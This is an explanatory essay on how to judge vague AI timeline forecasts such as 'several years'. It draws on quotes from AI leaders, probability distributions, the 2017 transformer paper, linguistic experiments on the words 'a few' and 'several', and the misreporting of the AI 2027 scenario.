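# How to judge AI forecasts of "several years", given the rate of progress since the transformer of 2017

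## What a forecast of "several years" leaves open

A forecast about artificial intelligence (AI) is a claim that some event, such as a machine matching human intelligence, will or will not happen by some future time. Company heads, researchers and journalists often make such forecasts, and governments and investors plan around them. Many of these forecasts give the time only as "soon", "a few years" or "several years", so there is no date on which everyone would have to agree that the forecast had failed.

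On 2 May 2023 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, told a Wall Street Journal conference that "we could be just a few years, maybe within a decade away" from artificial general intelligence (AGI). *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’* (Bove, 2023) describes AGI as the point where a machine can understand the world at least as well as a human.

A reader who takes "a few years" to mean three would judge the forecast wrong, because May 2026 passed without AGI, at least in Hassabis's opinion. Later in 2026 he still placed it two to three years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Another reader, who relies on "within a decade", would wait until May 2033 to judge it. Both readings are fair, so the two could disagree for seven years. A more lenient reader could refuse to call the forecast wrong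 even then, because it says "could".

Hassabis's later statements don't settle it. Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* (2025) quotes him calling AGI "probably a handful of years away" in January 2025. That December he said "5 to 10 years" in an interview for Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025), which means the end of 2030 to the end of 2035. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that by May 2026 his estimate was four years or even sooner, so 2030 at the latest. He later gave 2028 or 2029. On the first reader's count, the earliest date in his estimate moved from 2026 to 2030 and then partly back. He may hardly have changed his mind on the second reader's count, because most of those dates fall within the original decade. Tom's Guide adds that Hassabis acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the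 public take the matter seriously, which is one more reason not to treat the wording as a measurement.

### The four parts of a forecast

A reader can't clearly judge a forecast unless it specifies an event, a time, a probability, and a direction. The direction is either "by" (the event will happen before the time is up) or "not before" (it will not).

A forecast can leave unclear what event would make it true, even when it has a number and a deadline. In 2025 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of the code in three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection that grades forecasts as they come due, marks this "False in the relevant sense" and comments that the number of lines is not a relevant metric. Somebody who counts lines at one company that uses AI heavily might grade it differently. The prediction also leaves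 open whose code counts, and how much of the work around the code. "AGI" is a larger case of the same problem. In January 2025 Hassabis defined it as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarizes it as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. The difference may be only a paraphrase, but "all" is much harder to reach than "a broad range", so a forecast could come true under the second definition and fail under the first.

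A forecast can be imprecise even when it is given in days. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, wrote in a September 2024 post that "it is possible" for superintelligence to arrive within "a few thousand days (!)". Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, calculated that 2,000 days is five and a half years and 5,000 days is just short of fourteen. Counted from the post, that range runs from early 2030 to the middle of 2038. Altman also wrote that "it may take longer", so the forecast has no latest date.

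Altman's sentence doesn't give a probability either. Someone could say "it is possible" whether they thought superintelligence had a 2% or a 90% chance of arriving in that period. Hassabis gave a probability in January 2026, when he put the chance of AGI "within the decade" at 50%, as paraphrased by Fortune (2026). But the deadline is again ambiguous, because "within the decade" could mean by the end of the 2020s or by January 2036.

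The question people most often forget to ask about a forecast of "several years" is whether it means "by then" or "not before then". In late 2023 Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, predicted that AI would match human intelligence within five years. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, had said that it would not come any time soon. DailyAI's *Meta’s AI chief Yann LeCun argues that AGI is far from imminent* (2023) quotes him as meaning "clearly not in the next 5 years". If both men mean the same event, one of them will be proved wrong by the end of 2028. The arrival of AGI before then would prove Huang right and LeCun wrong at once, but its absence can't settle either forecast until the five years are over. Anyone who finds no AGI halfway through has therefore learned only a little about both forecasts.

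It can be hard to tell whether "several years" means at least that long or at most that long. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief LeCun says next-gen AI needs emotions to set goals* reports that LeCun later told a panel at Johns Hopkins University that AGI was not centuries or even decades away but still several years off. That reads as a forecast with a minimum of several years and a maximum of somewhere under two decades. The introductory site AISafety.info quotes what looks like the same remark in his own words: "it's not centuries, it may not be decades, but it's several years". Because he said "may", the quoted forecast could still be right if AGI has not arrived by 2045, but the paraphrased one would be wrong.

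By contrast, the AI researcher Andrew Critch supplied all four parts in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* records his 75% probability of AGI by the end of 2028, where AGI means AI that can replace human workers in the "power-weighted majority of human jobs" at lower cost. Readers checking the forecast in January 2029 will know what it claimed, though they will still have to decide how to weight jobs by power.

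### A spread of dates instead of one date

Critch also gave different probabilities for other years, and that is the fuller way to state a forecast. Nobody who thinks about it believes in a single date. What a careful forecaster has is a *probability distribution* over dates, meaning a list of the possible times with a probability for each, adding up to 100%. Here is an invented one, as somebody might write it down at the end of 2026:

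| The event happens in | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
| 2029 | 15% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| 2031 | 8% | 63% |
| 2032 to 2036 | 17% | 80% |
| after 2036, or never | 20% | 100% |

The *mode*, or modal date, is the most likely year, which here is 2028. (The 17% in the row for 2032 to 2036 is spread over five years, a little over 3% each.) The *median* is the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. Here it is 2030, because the running total passes 50% during that year.

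Both numbers are valid answers to "when do you expect it?", but they differ by two years because the distribution has a long tail: the event cannot happen before now, but it could happen much later. If a newspaper prints the mode, the headline will be "AI expert predicts 2028". If the event has not happened by the end of 2028, readers will conclude that the expert was wrong, even though the expert gave a 70% chance that it would take longer.

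Suppose 2027 and 2028 pass, the event has not happened, and the forecaster has learned nothing else. The first two rows drop out, and the remaining 70 points have to be scaled up to 100%. Half of 70 is 35, and the rows for 2029, 2030 and 2031 hold 33 between them, so the median now falls in 2032, two years later than before, even though the forecaster hasn't changed their mind. A consistent forecaster's date should slide somewhat in this way, so people are only sometimes right when they mock AI forecasts, as they often do, for always being a few years off. Readers need the full list of probabilities to tell whether a forecaster is being consistent or evasive.

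A range is still ambiguous if the forecaster doesn't say how much probability it covers. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave "five to twenty" years in 2025 for AI that can learn as well as a person. How surprised he should be if such AI has not arrived by year twenty-one depends on whether he puts half of his probability inside that range or nearly all of it. A median is more useful, particularly for a concrete event. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave 2028 as his median for AI that can do his small business's taxes from end to end, including chasing the missing receipts and sending the form to the tax office. His forecast will be easier to grade than Sutskever's. *2025 in AI predictions* lists both.

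### Language models, benchmarks and the transformer

Most of the AI forecasts that people now argue over concern systems descended from the transformer, a design introduced in 2017.

A *language model* is a program that takes a stretch of text and estimates how likely each word in its vocabulary is to come next. Its output is again a probability distribution, this time over words. In LeCun and Manyika's published conversation *Learning Abstractions* (2026), LeCun explains that this is feasible for text because the number of possible words is finite, so a program can assign a probability to every one, even though nobody can predict the exact next word. He says nobody knows how to do the same for all possible next frames of a video. During training, the program processes a great deal of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called *parameters*, to give more probability to the words that came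 next. To write, it picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring method for comparing systems. A standard one in 2017 was English-to-German translation. According to *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), the training data held about 4.5 million sentence pairs, and systems were scored on a separate set of news text using BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy). BLEU measures how much the machine's wording overlaps with a human translation, on a scale up to 100.

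The best translation programs before 2017 were mostly *recurrent* networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update a running summary after each word. Each summary depends on the previous one, so the network can't compute the summary at word 50 until it has computed the first 49. This makes poor use of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, because they get their speed from doing thousands of calculations at once. Information about the first word also has to last through 49 updates to affect the summary at word 50.

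In June 2017 Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, threw out the recurrence. Their design, the *transformer*, relies on an operation called attention, which compares every word in the text with every other word directly. It goes like this:

1. From each word the network computes three lists of numbers: a *query* (roughly, what this word is looking for), a *key* (what it has to offer) and a *value* (the content it passes on).
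2. It multiplies a word's query with the key of every word in the text. A good match gives a large number.
3. It scales these numbers down and turns them into weights that add up to 1.
4. The word's new representation is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight.

In symbols, Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns numbers into weights. In "the committee read the report and criticised its length", the query of "its" should match the key of "report", and the network then adds information about "report" to "its" in a single step, however far apart the two words are. The published model ran eight such comparisons in parallel in each of six stacked layers. Attention by itself ignores word order, so the network also adds a signal to each word that marks its position.

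These comparisons don't depend on one another, so during training a GPU can do them for all the words at once. The model still writes one word at a time, which Vaswani and colleagues listed as something to improve. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the text quadruples the comparisons, though this hardly mattered for single sentences.

The transformer's results were good, but a reader in 2017 could have taken them for an ordinary advance in translation. The larger model scored 28.4 BLEU on English to German, compared with 26.36 for the best earlier system, which combined several models. For English to French, the paper gives 41.8 in the abstract and results table but 41.0 in the text. Both figures beat the best earlier single model, which scored 40.56, but only 41.8 beats the best earlier combination of models, which scored 41.29.

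The amount of computation used in training was the more important number. The larger model had 213 million parameters and trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs. Vaswani and colleagues multiplied the training time by the number of chips and by an estimated 9.5 trillion operations per second for each chip, to get 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. A smaller version took twelve hours and 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations. It scored 27.3 on English to German, so it also beat the previous best system, with about one twenty-third of that system's computation. The ratio is rough because the chip speeds are estimates, but even with a sizeable error the smaller model would have used far less computation.

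Bigger models did better when the team varied the design. On the German development set, two layers scored 23.7, six scored 25.8 and the large version scored 26.4. This finding is of limited use for a recurrent network, because training a bigger model on more text takes longer. A transformer's training divides well among many chips, so a laboratory with more money could buy more chips and train a larger model in a reasonable time. Laboratories did so for the next nine years. By 2019, the *MLPerf* suite kept only one recurrent network among its tests, alongside a transformer that translated more accurately.

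### Why 2017 is the yardstick

From June 2017 to October 2026 is nine years and four months. "Several years" is more than half of that period if it means five, and three quarters if it means seven. (The next section discusses experiments on what people take the word to mean.) Hassabis's "within a decade" is longer than the whole period. So a person who says that something is still several years off is making quite a large claim about how little will change, since it implies that another period like the one since late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, will not be enough. That may be true, but saying that several years will be enough is also a large claim, because a great deal can happen in five years without the predicted thing happening.

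A forecast can be right about its event and still give the listener a poor idea of what will happen in the meantime. In April 2017, LeCun said that researchers were "still decades away" from machines that match human intelligence, as Castellanos (2017) reported in *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away From Matching*. The site OODA Loop quotes his response, in the same speech, to the idea that some secretive company might have a solution in five years: "It's not happening". He was right that nobody would have AGI by April 2022. But the transformer paper appeared two months after the speech and introduced the design behind nearly everything since. In LeCun and Manyika, he recalls that the design surprised quite a few people, and that he had not expected this kind of learning to succeed mainly with text. By the time of the Johns Hopkins panel, his own forecast had shrunk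 from "decades" to "several years".

The choice of 2017 as a starting point is open to objection. LeCun begins his account of modern AI about fifteen years back, with the neural networks that took over speech recognition within eighteen months of the first papers, and "several years" looks shorter when compared with fifteen. He also doubts that language models alone lead to human-level AI, and Hassabis has said that one or two more breakthroughs may be necessary. If they are right, the record since 2017 measures progress on an approach that will not reach human-level AI by itself. Still, most current forecasts are about the systems in that record, and it includes one breakthrough with known dates before and after it. The record can show how much progress a period of a given length has brought, but not how much remains to be done before AGI.

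Judging the forecast therefore takes four steps, in a fixed order. The first is to decide what period the words cover, based on how people use them, before looking at whether the forecast is doing well. The second is to compare that period with the progress made in periods of the same length since 2017. The third is to write down what would count as the event and set calendar dates for checking, while the outcome is still unknown and neither side can adjust the rules to fit it. The fourth is to score the forecast on those dates.

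## How many years people hear in "a few" and "several"

Dictionaries usually define "several" as more than two but not many. For a forecast of "several years", that sets a minimum of three years but no maximum, so readers can't tell when the forecast has failed. Experiments are more useful because they collect the numbers people have in mind when they read the word.

Katzir and Ariel (2023), in *A few or several?*, gave American English speakers four sentences that looked like product reviews, about dents in a laptop, missing pages in a notebook, useless buttons on a remote control and missing crayons in an art set. Each person saw "a few" in two of the sentences and "several" in the other two. Participants first judged how satisfied each customer was, and later typed in how many dents, missing pages, useless buttons or missing crayons they thought there were. The average answer was 3.71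 for "a few" and 5.47 for "several".

People disagreed a good deal, especially about "several". The standard deviation (SD), which measures how far answers typically lie from the average, was 1.95 for "a few" and 3.46 for "several". The number of people behind these figures is not quite clear. Katzir and Ariel report 93 participants and 11 exclusions, which would leave 82, but their results include 93 to 95 answers for each product, and their test of the difference between the two words also fits about 93 people. So 93 is probably the number who remained after the exclusions. With either number, the difference is much too large to be due to chance.

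Readers also rated the customers' satisfaction lower when the review had "several" faults (18.9 points on average) than when it had "a few" (30.8). After Katzir and Ariel allowed for the number each reader had in mind, "several" still lowered the rating by about ten points. They think this is because "several" makes people picture separate dents, each of which counts against the laptop, while "a few" lumps them together, but the experiment can't confirm that. The effect matters for forecasts because, even if both mean five years, somebody who argues that there is plenty of time to prepare for human-level AI has a reason to say "several years", and somebody who argues that there isn't has a reason to say "a few".

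The meanings of "a few" and "several" also overlap. In a second experiment, 480 people rated the coherence of short dialogues on a scale from 1 to 7. In some, one person said "She has a few problems" and the other answered either "Yes, she has several" or "No, she has several". Most people found both answers acceptable, with average ratings of 5.78 for "yes" and 5.32 for "no". (The text gives 4.78 for "yes" in one place, which looks like a misprint.) When "four" and "six" replaced "a few" and "several", "yes" averaged only 2.01 and "no" averaged 6.23. A forecaster who says "several years" in one interview and "a few years" in the next has therefore not clearly changed the forecast.

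The choice between "a few" and "several" also depends on the unit of time. Katzir and Ariel counted how often each came before particular nouns in a large collection of American English. "A few" was over seven times as common as "several" before "minutes" (12,468 cases to 1,668), but less than twice as common before "weeks" (5,510 to 3,108). "Several" was more common before "decades" (1,947 to 582). "Years" is not among the fifteen most distinctive nouns for either, so English speakers probably use both with it fairly freely.

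### Turning the averages into years

Suppose people read "several years" the way they read "several dents". The average and the SD are then enough for a rough estimate of how many readers hear three years, or five, or ten. An ordinary bell curve won't do, because with an average of 5.47 and an SD of 3.46 it would have about 6% of readers hearing a negative number of years. A *lognormal* curve avoids this. It assumes that the logarithms of the answers follow a bell curve, so every answer is above zero and a few can be very large. For "several" the calculation goes like this:

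1. Divide the SD by the average: 3.46 / 5.47 = 0.633.
2. Square the result and add 1, which gives 1.400. The natural logarithm of 1.400 is 0.337, and the square root of 0.337 is 0.580. This is the SD of the logarithms.
3. Divide the average by the square root of 1.400 to get the median: 5.47 / 1.183 = 4.6 years. Half of the readers hear less than this and half hear more.
4. On a bell curve, the middle 80% lies within 1.28 SDs of the center. Here 1.28 × 0.580 = 0.743, and e^0.743 = 2.10. Dividing the median by 2.10 gives 2.2 years, and multiplying it by 2.10 gives 9.7 years.

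The same steps for "a few" give a ratio of 0.526 and an SD of the logarithms of 0.494.

| | "a few years" | "several years" |
|---|---|---|
| Average reading | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| Median reading | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| 10% of readers hear less than | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 10% of readers hear more than | 6.2 | 9.7 |

The median for "several years" is almost exactly half the length of the transformer era, and the top of the range is slightly longer than the whole era. Only about 53% of readings on this curve fall between three and seven years, the range many people would guess for "several". The rest split almost evenly between lower and higher numbers. "A few" and "several" also overlap so much that if one person reads "a few years" and another reads "several years", there is about a one in three chance that the first person has the longer period in mind.

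The curve is an approximation. It puts 23% of the readings of "several" below three, although dictionary definitions exclude such readings. Part of this comes from fitting a smooth curve to the whole numbers people typed. If everything from 2.5 upward counts as at least three, the share falls to 14%. The curve also pools four products, so some of its width reflects differences between products, such as laptops and crayons, rather than between people. Earlier studies that Katzir and Ariel cite found that the number people attach to such words depends on what they are counting and on the size of the group it comes from. The range for years could easily be narrower or wider than the range for dents.

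These percentages describe how readers interpret the phrase. About 90% of readings are below 9.7 years, but that doesn't mean the event has a 90% chance of happening within 9.7 years. If a forecaster says "several years" when she means six, and thinks the event has only a 50% chance of happening by then, her readers will hear anything from two years to ten, and none of them will learn about the 50%. If she says "six years" instead, they will mostly agree on the period, but she will be just as uncertain about the event.

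An experiment with "several years" in actual forecasts would be much better evidence than dents. The closest is the questionnaire in *Cognitive Analysis of Imprecise Temporal Expressions*, in which people read that a man spent six months in one department "and then several months in the Sales department", then gave a lower and an upper number of months. Asking for a range is better than asking for a single number, because one reader may accept anything from three to eight. However, the questions about years used phrases such as "about 15 years", and none used "several years".

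Tissot, Didonet Del Fabro and colleagues, in *Normalisation of imprecise temporal expressions extracted from text*, describe the meanings of these phrases with shapes such as a trapezoid, in which the phrase fits completely over a middle stretch and less and less well toward either end. For "several years", the middle stretch might be four to six, with three and eight as doubtful cases. A lognormal curve for a whole population can't show whether an individual reader accepts a range of numbers in this way. If most readers do, they disagree less than the table suggests.

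### How the event changes the period

People interpret a vague time word as a longer or shorter period depending on the event it describes. In an experiment on Dutch, Van Jaarsveld and Schreuder (1985) found that the period depends on how long such events last and how often people think they happen.

Kenneweg, Balcerak Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study on Vague Deictic Temporal Adverbials*, tested how people interpret vague time expressions in English with five online surveys of 100 people each. Each survey covered one event in the life of an imaginary man called Tom: brushing his teeth, his birthday, a vacation, a year abroad or his marriage. Participants read, for example, that Tom's birthday was one day ago, and then rated on a five-point scale how well "Tom had his birthday recently" applied. They did the same for "just", "some time ago" and "long time ago", with seven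 periods for each.

For all four expressions, the ratings changed fastest with time for brushing teeth, followed in order by the birthday, the vacation, the year abroad and the marriage. The curves had the same general shape for every event and differed mainly in how much time they spanned. So a marriage can still be "recent" after a period that would sound absurd for brushing teeth.

A later paper, *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues, 2025), indicates the size of the effect. It adds a sixth event, a sabbatical, and describes all the ratings with one curve for each event and one for each expression. The event's curve converts the time since the event into a number between 0.5 and 1, which changes quickly for short, frequent events and slowly for long, rare ones. The expression's curve then converts that number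 into a rating of how well the expression fits. In the model, events differ only in the spread of their curves, which is 935 minutes (about 16 hours) for brushing teeth, about seven months for a birthday and about 4.4 years for a marriage.

Based on the published values, "recently" fits half as well as a perfect match about two hours after brushing teeth, about a month after a birthday, and about seven months after a marriage. These times are rough because the paper rounds its values to two decimals. The model's predictions also differ from individual ratings by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is most of a step on the five-point scale.

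One weakness of the surveys is that the researchers chose the periods for each event from their own experience. For "recently", the periods went up to one day for brushing teeth and up to a year for marriage. People tend to use the whole of a rating scale, whatever its range, so the chosen periods may have produced some of the difference. They probably didn't produce all of it, since hardly anyone would say they had "just" brushed their teeth a week ago.

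It's harder to say how far this applies to AI forecasts, because all of Tom's events are ordinary and in the past. Cao and Schuster, in *Semantic-Pragmatic Adaptation to Variable Use of Temporal Expressions* (2025), found some evidence that the situation also matters for future periods. They showed people either a man in an airport queue under a sign with the remaining waiting time, or a woman about to lie down with a timer running on her phone, and asked them to divide 100 points among things that person might say. "For a bit" averaged only 8 points for 45 minutes in the queue, but at least 35 for lying down at every period tested up to an hour. However, the two groups had only 17 and 15 people after exclusions, and the longest wait was two hours.

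Human-level AI would be an enormous event and would arrive only once, so readers may allow it a long time, as with the marriage. But AI news comes weekly and new models come every few months, so people who follow the field may be used to short periods and become impatient sooner. No experiment so far shows which influence is stronger. A simple test would give one group the sentence "the company will release a new chatbot in several years", give another group the same sentence about human-level AI, and ask both how many years they think "several" means.

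Whatever the direction of the effect, it should be much smaller for "several years" than for "soon" or "recently", because "several" is a count and "years" fixes the unit. The spread for a marriage is more than seven times the spread for a birthday. If "several years" stretched that much, its median would go from 4.6 years to 34, and nobody calls 34 years "several years". "Soon" has no such limit, so a forecast that human-level AI will arrive "soon" could mean months to one reader and ten years to another. The lognormal figures don't apply to "soon", because they come from counts.

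### Units and speakers

People also judge how exact a forecast is by the unit of time it uses. In *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, Zhang and Schwarz (2012) told 90 students that a construction project would take "1 year", "12 months" or "52 weeks", and asked them to mark the earliest and latest likely completion dates on a calendar. The two dates were 140 days apart for "1 year", 105 for "12 months" and 84 for "52 weeks". Zhang and Schwarz explain this by the ordinary rules of conversation, under which a cooperative speaker doesn't sound more exact than their knowledge allows. A listener who hears "52 weeks" therefore assumes that somebody worked out the time in weeks.

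The students' latest dates were further from the stated date than their earliest ones, presumably because people expect building projects to run late. A person who hears "three years" from an AI company may likewise take it to mean "three years, or a fair bit longer".

In another of their experiments, which is closer to an AI forecast, 128 people read that a car maker would launch a new car based on cutting-edge technology in either "2 years" or "104 weeks". They then estimated how late it would be if it was late. When the news came from the company's chief research officer, they expected a delay of 17.6 months after "2 years" and 9.6 months after "104 weeks". When it came from a rumor on a fan website, the estimates were 17.4 and 13.8 months, a difference that could easily be chance. The evidence that the source changes the effect of the unit is weak for the length of the delay (p = 0.08)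 and stronger for how likely people thought the car was to launch on time (p < 0.05). A further study, about a power cut, had a similar result. The unit made a difference when the electricity company had a reputation for honesty, but not when it had repeatedly falsified its accounts.

The power cut example also shows that a coarse unit doesn't always suggest delay. People gave the honest company a 43% chance of finishing early if it promised power within "4 days", but only 17% if it promised "96 hours". Zhang and Schwarz attribute this to experience, since American power cuts usually end sooner than that. Readers can rely more on their existing beliefs when a promise is vague, and beliefs about AI differ far more than beliefs about power cuts. A reader who expects rapid progress will probably hear "several years" as three or four, while one who has seen many predictions fail will probably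 hear eight. Altman's "a few thousand days" combines a fine unit with a vague number, which Zhang and Schwarz didn't test.

Readers can also learn how a particular speaker uses a vague phrase. In a second experiment by Cao and Schuster, 60 people listened to the man in the airport queue. Half of them heard him say "for a bit" whenever the sign showed 30 minutes, and the other half heard "for a while". After only five such examples, mixed in with a few others, each group expected him to keep using the phrases the same way. Cao and Schuster note that one group also saw longer waits on average, which might account for part of the result.

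If a forecaster says "several years" in one place and gives a number in another at about the same time, judges should use the number. It is better evidence of what the forecaster meant than an average of how other people interpret the phrase. Judges should use the 4.6 years and the range around it only when the forecaster never gives a number.

### Dates and durations

A forecaster can avoid most of these problems by giving a calendar date. "By 2030" is slightly ambiguous, because it can mean before 2030 begins or before it ends. Those deadlines are a little over three and a little over four years from October 2026. But one year of ambiguity is small compared with the seven-and-a-half-year range for "several years".

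A date also stays fixed when people repeat it, whereas "in four years" means October 2030 if somebody says it in October 2026 and October 2031 if they say it a year later. The forecast has then moved by a year without anyone having to announce a change. "Several years" can move in the same way, and the change is even harder to notice because there is no number to compare.

However, a date alone doesn't tell readers how exact the forecaster means to be. Zhang and Schwarz gave all three groups of students calendars with the project's expected end date already marked. The students who had read "1 year" still allowed almost two months more around that date than those who had read "52 weeks".

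## How AI forecasters and commentators state time

Some AI forecasters give a calendar date, but many use one of five looser forms. The table gives two forecasts for each form, one of fast progress and one that is slower or more doubtful. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes all of these forecasts except the AI Futures Project's, which is from January 2026.

| Form | Expects it soon | Expects it later, or doubts it |
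|---|---|---|
| Bare quantity | Anthony Aguirre: humanity has "about a year or two left" to decide whether machines replace it | Andrew Ng: AGI is "still decades away or longer" |
| Range | Dario Amodei: AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks is quite likely in 2 to 3 years | Dean Ball: AI built to excel where language models now fail will arrive between 2029 and 2035 |
| Possibility | Kevin Roose: a company will claim AGI "possibly as soon as this year" | Thane Ruthenis: people probably have until 2030, "maybe well into 2030s" |
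| Marker | Sam Altman: AGI will probably come "during this president's term" | Gordon Worley: about 70% odds that nobody solves "steering" within 5 years, and so no AGI |
| Refusal to date | AI Futures Project, publisher of *AI 2027*: "we certainly cannot confidently predict a specific year" | Steven Byrnes: "probably 5 to 25 years", but "who knows!" |

Altman's forecast is the easiest to check because it has a fixed deadline, the end of the president's term on 20 January 2029, although he gives its probability only as "probably". Worley's is harder because a judge would have to decide whether anybody had solved "steering" (presumably, controlling what an AI aims at) as well as whether AGI existed. Aguirre's "year or two" is the time he thinks people have left to make a decision, so it isn't strictly a forecast about AI, and the machines could arrive later.

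A forecast that something could happen "as soon as" a given year only gives an earliest date, so it can't fail if the event comes late or never. Roose, a technology journalist, predicted only that a company would claim to have built AGI, possibly as soon as "this year" but "probably in 2026 or 2027". Quoting him only on "this year" leaves out the later dates, which readers can check and which could turn out wrong.

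"Not before" forecasts have the opposite weakness. Bindu Reddy wrote in 2025 that true AGI was "at least 18 months away". Her forecast would be wrong if AGI came sooner, but equally right if it took two years or fifty. Daniel Jeffries ruled out AI doing every human job within a year or two, and his forecast at least has an end date, in 2027. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, said that language models would not be "representative of the leading edge of AI for more than a decade". He probably meant that something else will overtake them within ten years, but he could also have meant that the models have already lost the lead and won't regain it for ten years.

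People who decline to give a date often still give a range. Byrnes says that nobody knows when the next paradigm (the approach that will succeed today's) will arrive, and then offers 5 to 25 years. His range implies that he would be surprised if it arrived in 2027, but it would be unfair to report the range as a prediction of 2050.

The compiler of the collection had to file every forecast under a year, and usually chose the latest year the wording allowed. Byrnes's forecast is filed under 2050, and Sutskever's "five to twenty" years under 2045. The compiler treated "decades" inconsistently, filing Ng's forecast under 2045 but the claim in the essay AI as Normal Technology that large economic effects will come "on the timescale of decades" under 2035. Reddy's minimum is filed under 2026, as if it were a deadline.

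### What a single number can mean

Somebody who says "I have a two-year timeline" is summarizing a whole probability distribution with one number. There are at least four ways to choose that number, including the mode, the median, and the earliest date the forecaster takes seriously. In the invented distribution from the first section, the mode was 2028 and the median was 2030. If the earliest serious date means the date by which the probability reaches 10%, it was the end of 2027.

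The fourth is the mean, or average, which doesn't exist for most AI forecasts. Calculating it requires multiplying each possible date by its probability and adding up the results, but a careful forecaster leaves some probability for "never", which has no date to multiply. Treating "never" as infinitely late would make the whole average infinite, even if "never" had only a 1% chance.

The forecaster can still average the cases in which the event happens. Suppose the last 20% of the invented distribution splits evenly, with 10% for "never" and 10% for dates after 2036 that average 2060. The mean of the 90% in which the event happens then falls in 2033. If the late dates average 2100 instead, the mean moves to 2038, even though the forecaster's view of the next ten years is the same. The median stays in 2030 in both cases.

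One person with one opinion could answer "2027", "2028", "2030" or "2033", depending on which statistic they report. Most forecasters who define their number use the median, but few define it in conversation. In 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said of AGI, "If I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me". This is more likely a gut feeling than a calculated mean, even though he said "average".

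Means and medians can also differ a lot in surveys. In a survey published in 2014, Müller and Bostrom asked some of the most cited living AI scientists by what year machines would have a 50% chance of human-level ability. According to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, the median answer was 2050 and the mean was 2072. For a 90% chance, the median was 2070 and the mean was 2168. These figures summarize many people's answers instead of the possibilities one person considers, but the cause of the gap is similar, since a few very late answers raise the mean and hardly affect the median.

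In *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander forecasts when AI will be able to do most knowledge work separately from when it will actually be used that widely. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then gives a 25% chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs less than three years after AGI arrives, and a 50% chance that it will take less than ten years.

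### How 2027 became a prediction

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and soon far exceeds human ability. The lead author was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. His co-author Eli Lifland recalls in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that the story's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing. His median had moved later by the time they published, but the whole team still thought 2027 was one of the most likely years, or close to it.

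At the launch, Alexander, who also worked on the scenario, answered "Sort of no" to the question of whether the team really expected things to move so fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's median as 2028, and explains that the team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely date and because changing it would be annoying. Other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning one with about a 20% chance of events moving at least that quickly.

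News outlets treated 2027 as a firm prediction. When Kokotajlo and his colleagues published a new model, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". TechCentral.ie wrote that the team now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "rather than in 2027", and superintelligence to arrive in 2034.

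The AI Futures Project team replied in January 2026 in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. They wrote that they had never been confident of 2027, and that several articles had compared their old modal date with a new number of a different kind. The new number was the model's output with every setting at its median. The website also used the settings of Lifland, whose dates are later than Kokotajlo's. *2025 in AI predictions* lists the output with Lifland's settings as May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, which fits the dates in TechCentral.ie.

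The shift looks different when medians are compared with medians and modes with modes. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved back about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030. Lifland's median moved further, from 2031 to January 2035. Kokotajlo's mode, the date he considered most likely, moved back only about a year, to 2028, and he gave AGI a 27% chance of arriving by then.

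The newspapers correctly reported that the forecasts had moved later, but wrongly suggested that Kokotajlo had promised 2027. In 2025 he had said that he expected strong AGI in 5 to 10 years, later than the few years the AI companies seemed to expect. But his team made the mistake easy by putting 2027 in their scenario's title and, as they admit, not reporting their old medians or their new modal date very prominently. Their next scenario, from July 2026, has 2040 in its title. According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), an article from a Hungarian science site, the team presents it as strategy, not prophecy, and thinks companies will probably build AI smarter than humans in the next 1 to 10 years. That range will be hard to misreport as a single date, but it can't be shown to be wrong before 2036.

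### Is AI always twenty years away?

People joke that AI is always a few years away, and in an older version of the joke it is always about twenty. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the twenty-year claim on 95 forecasts of human-level AI, taken from a collection of 257 AI predictions dating from 1950 onward.

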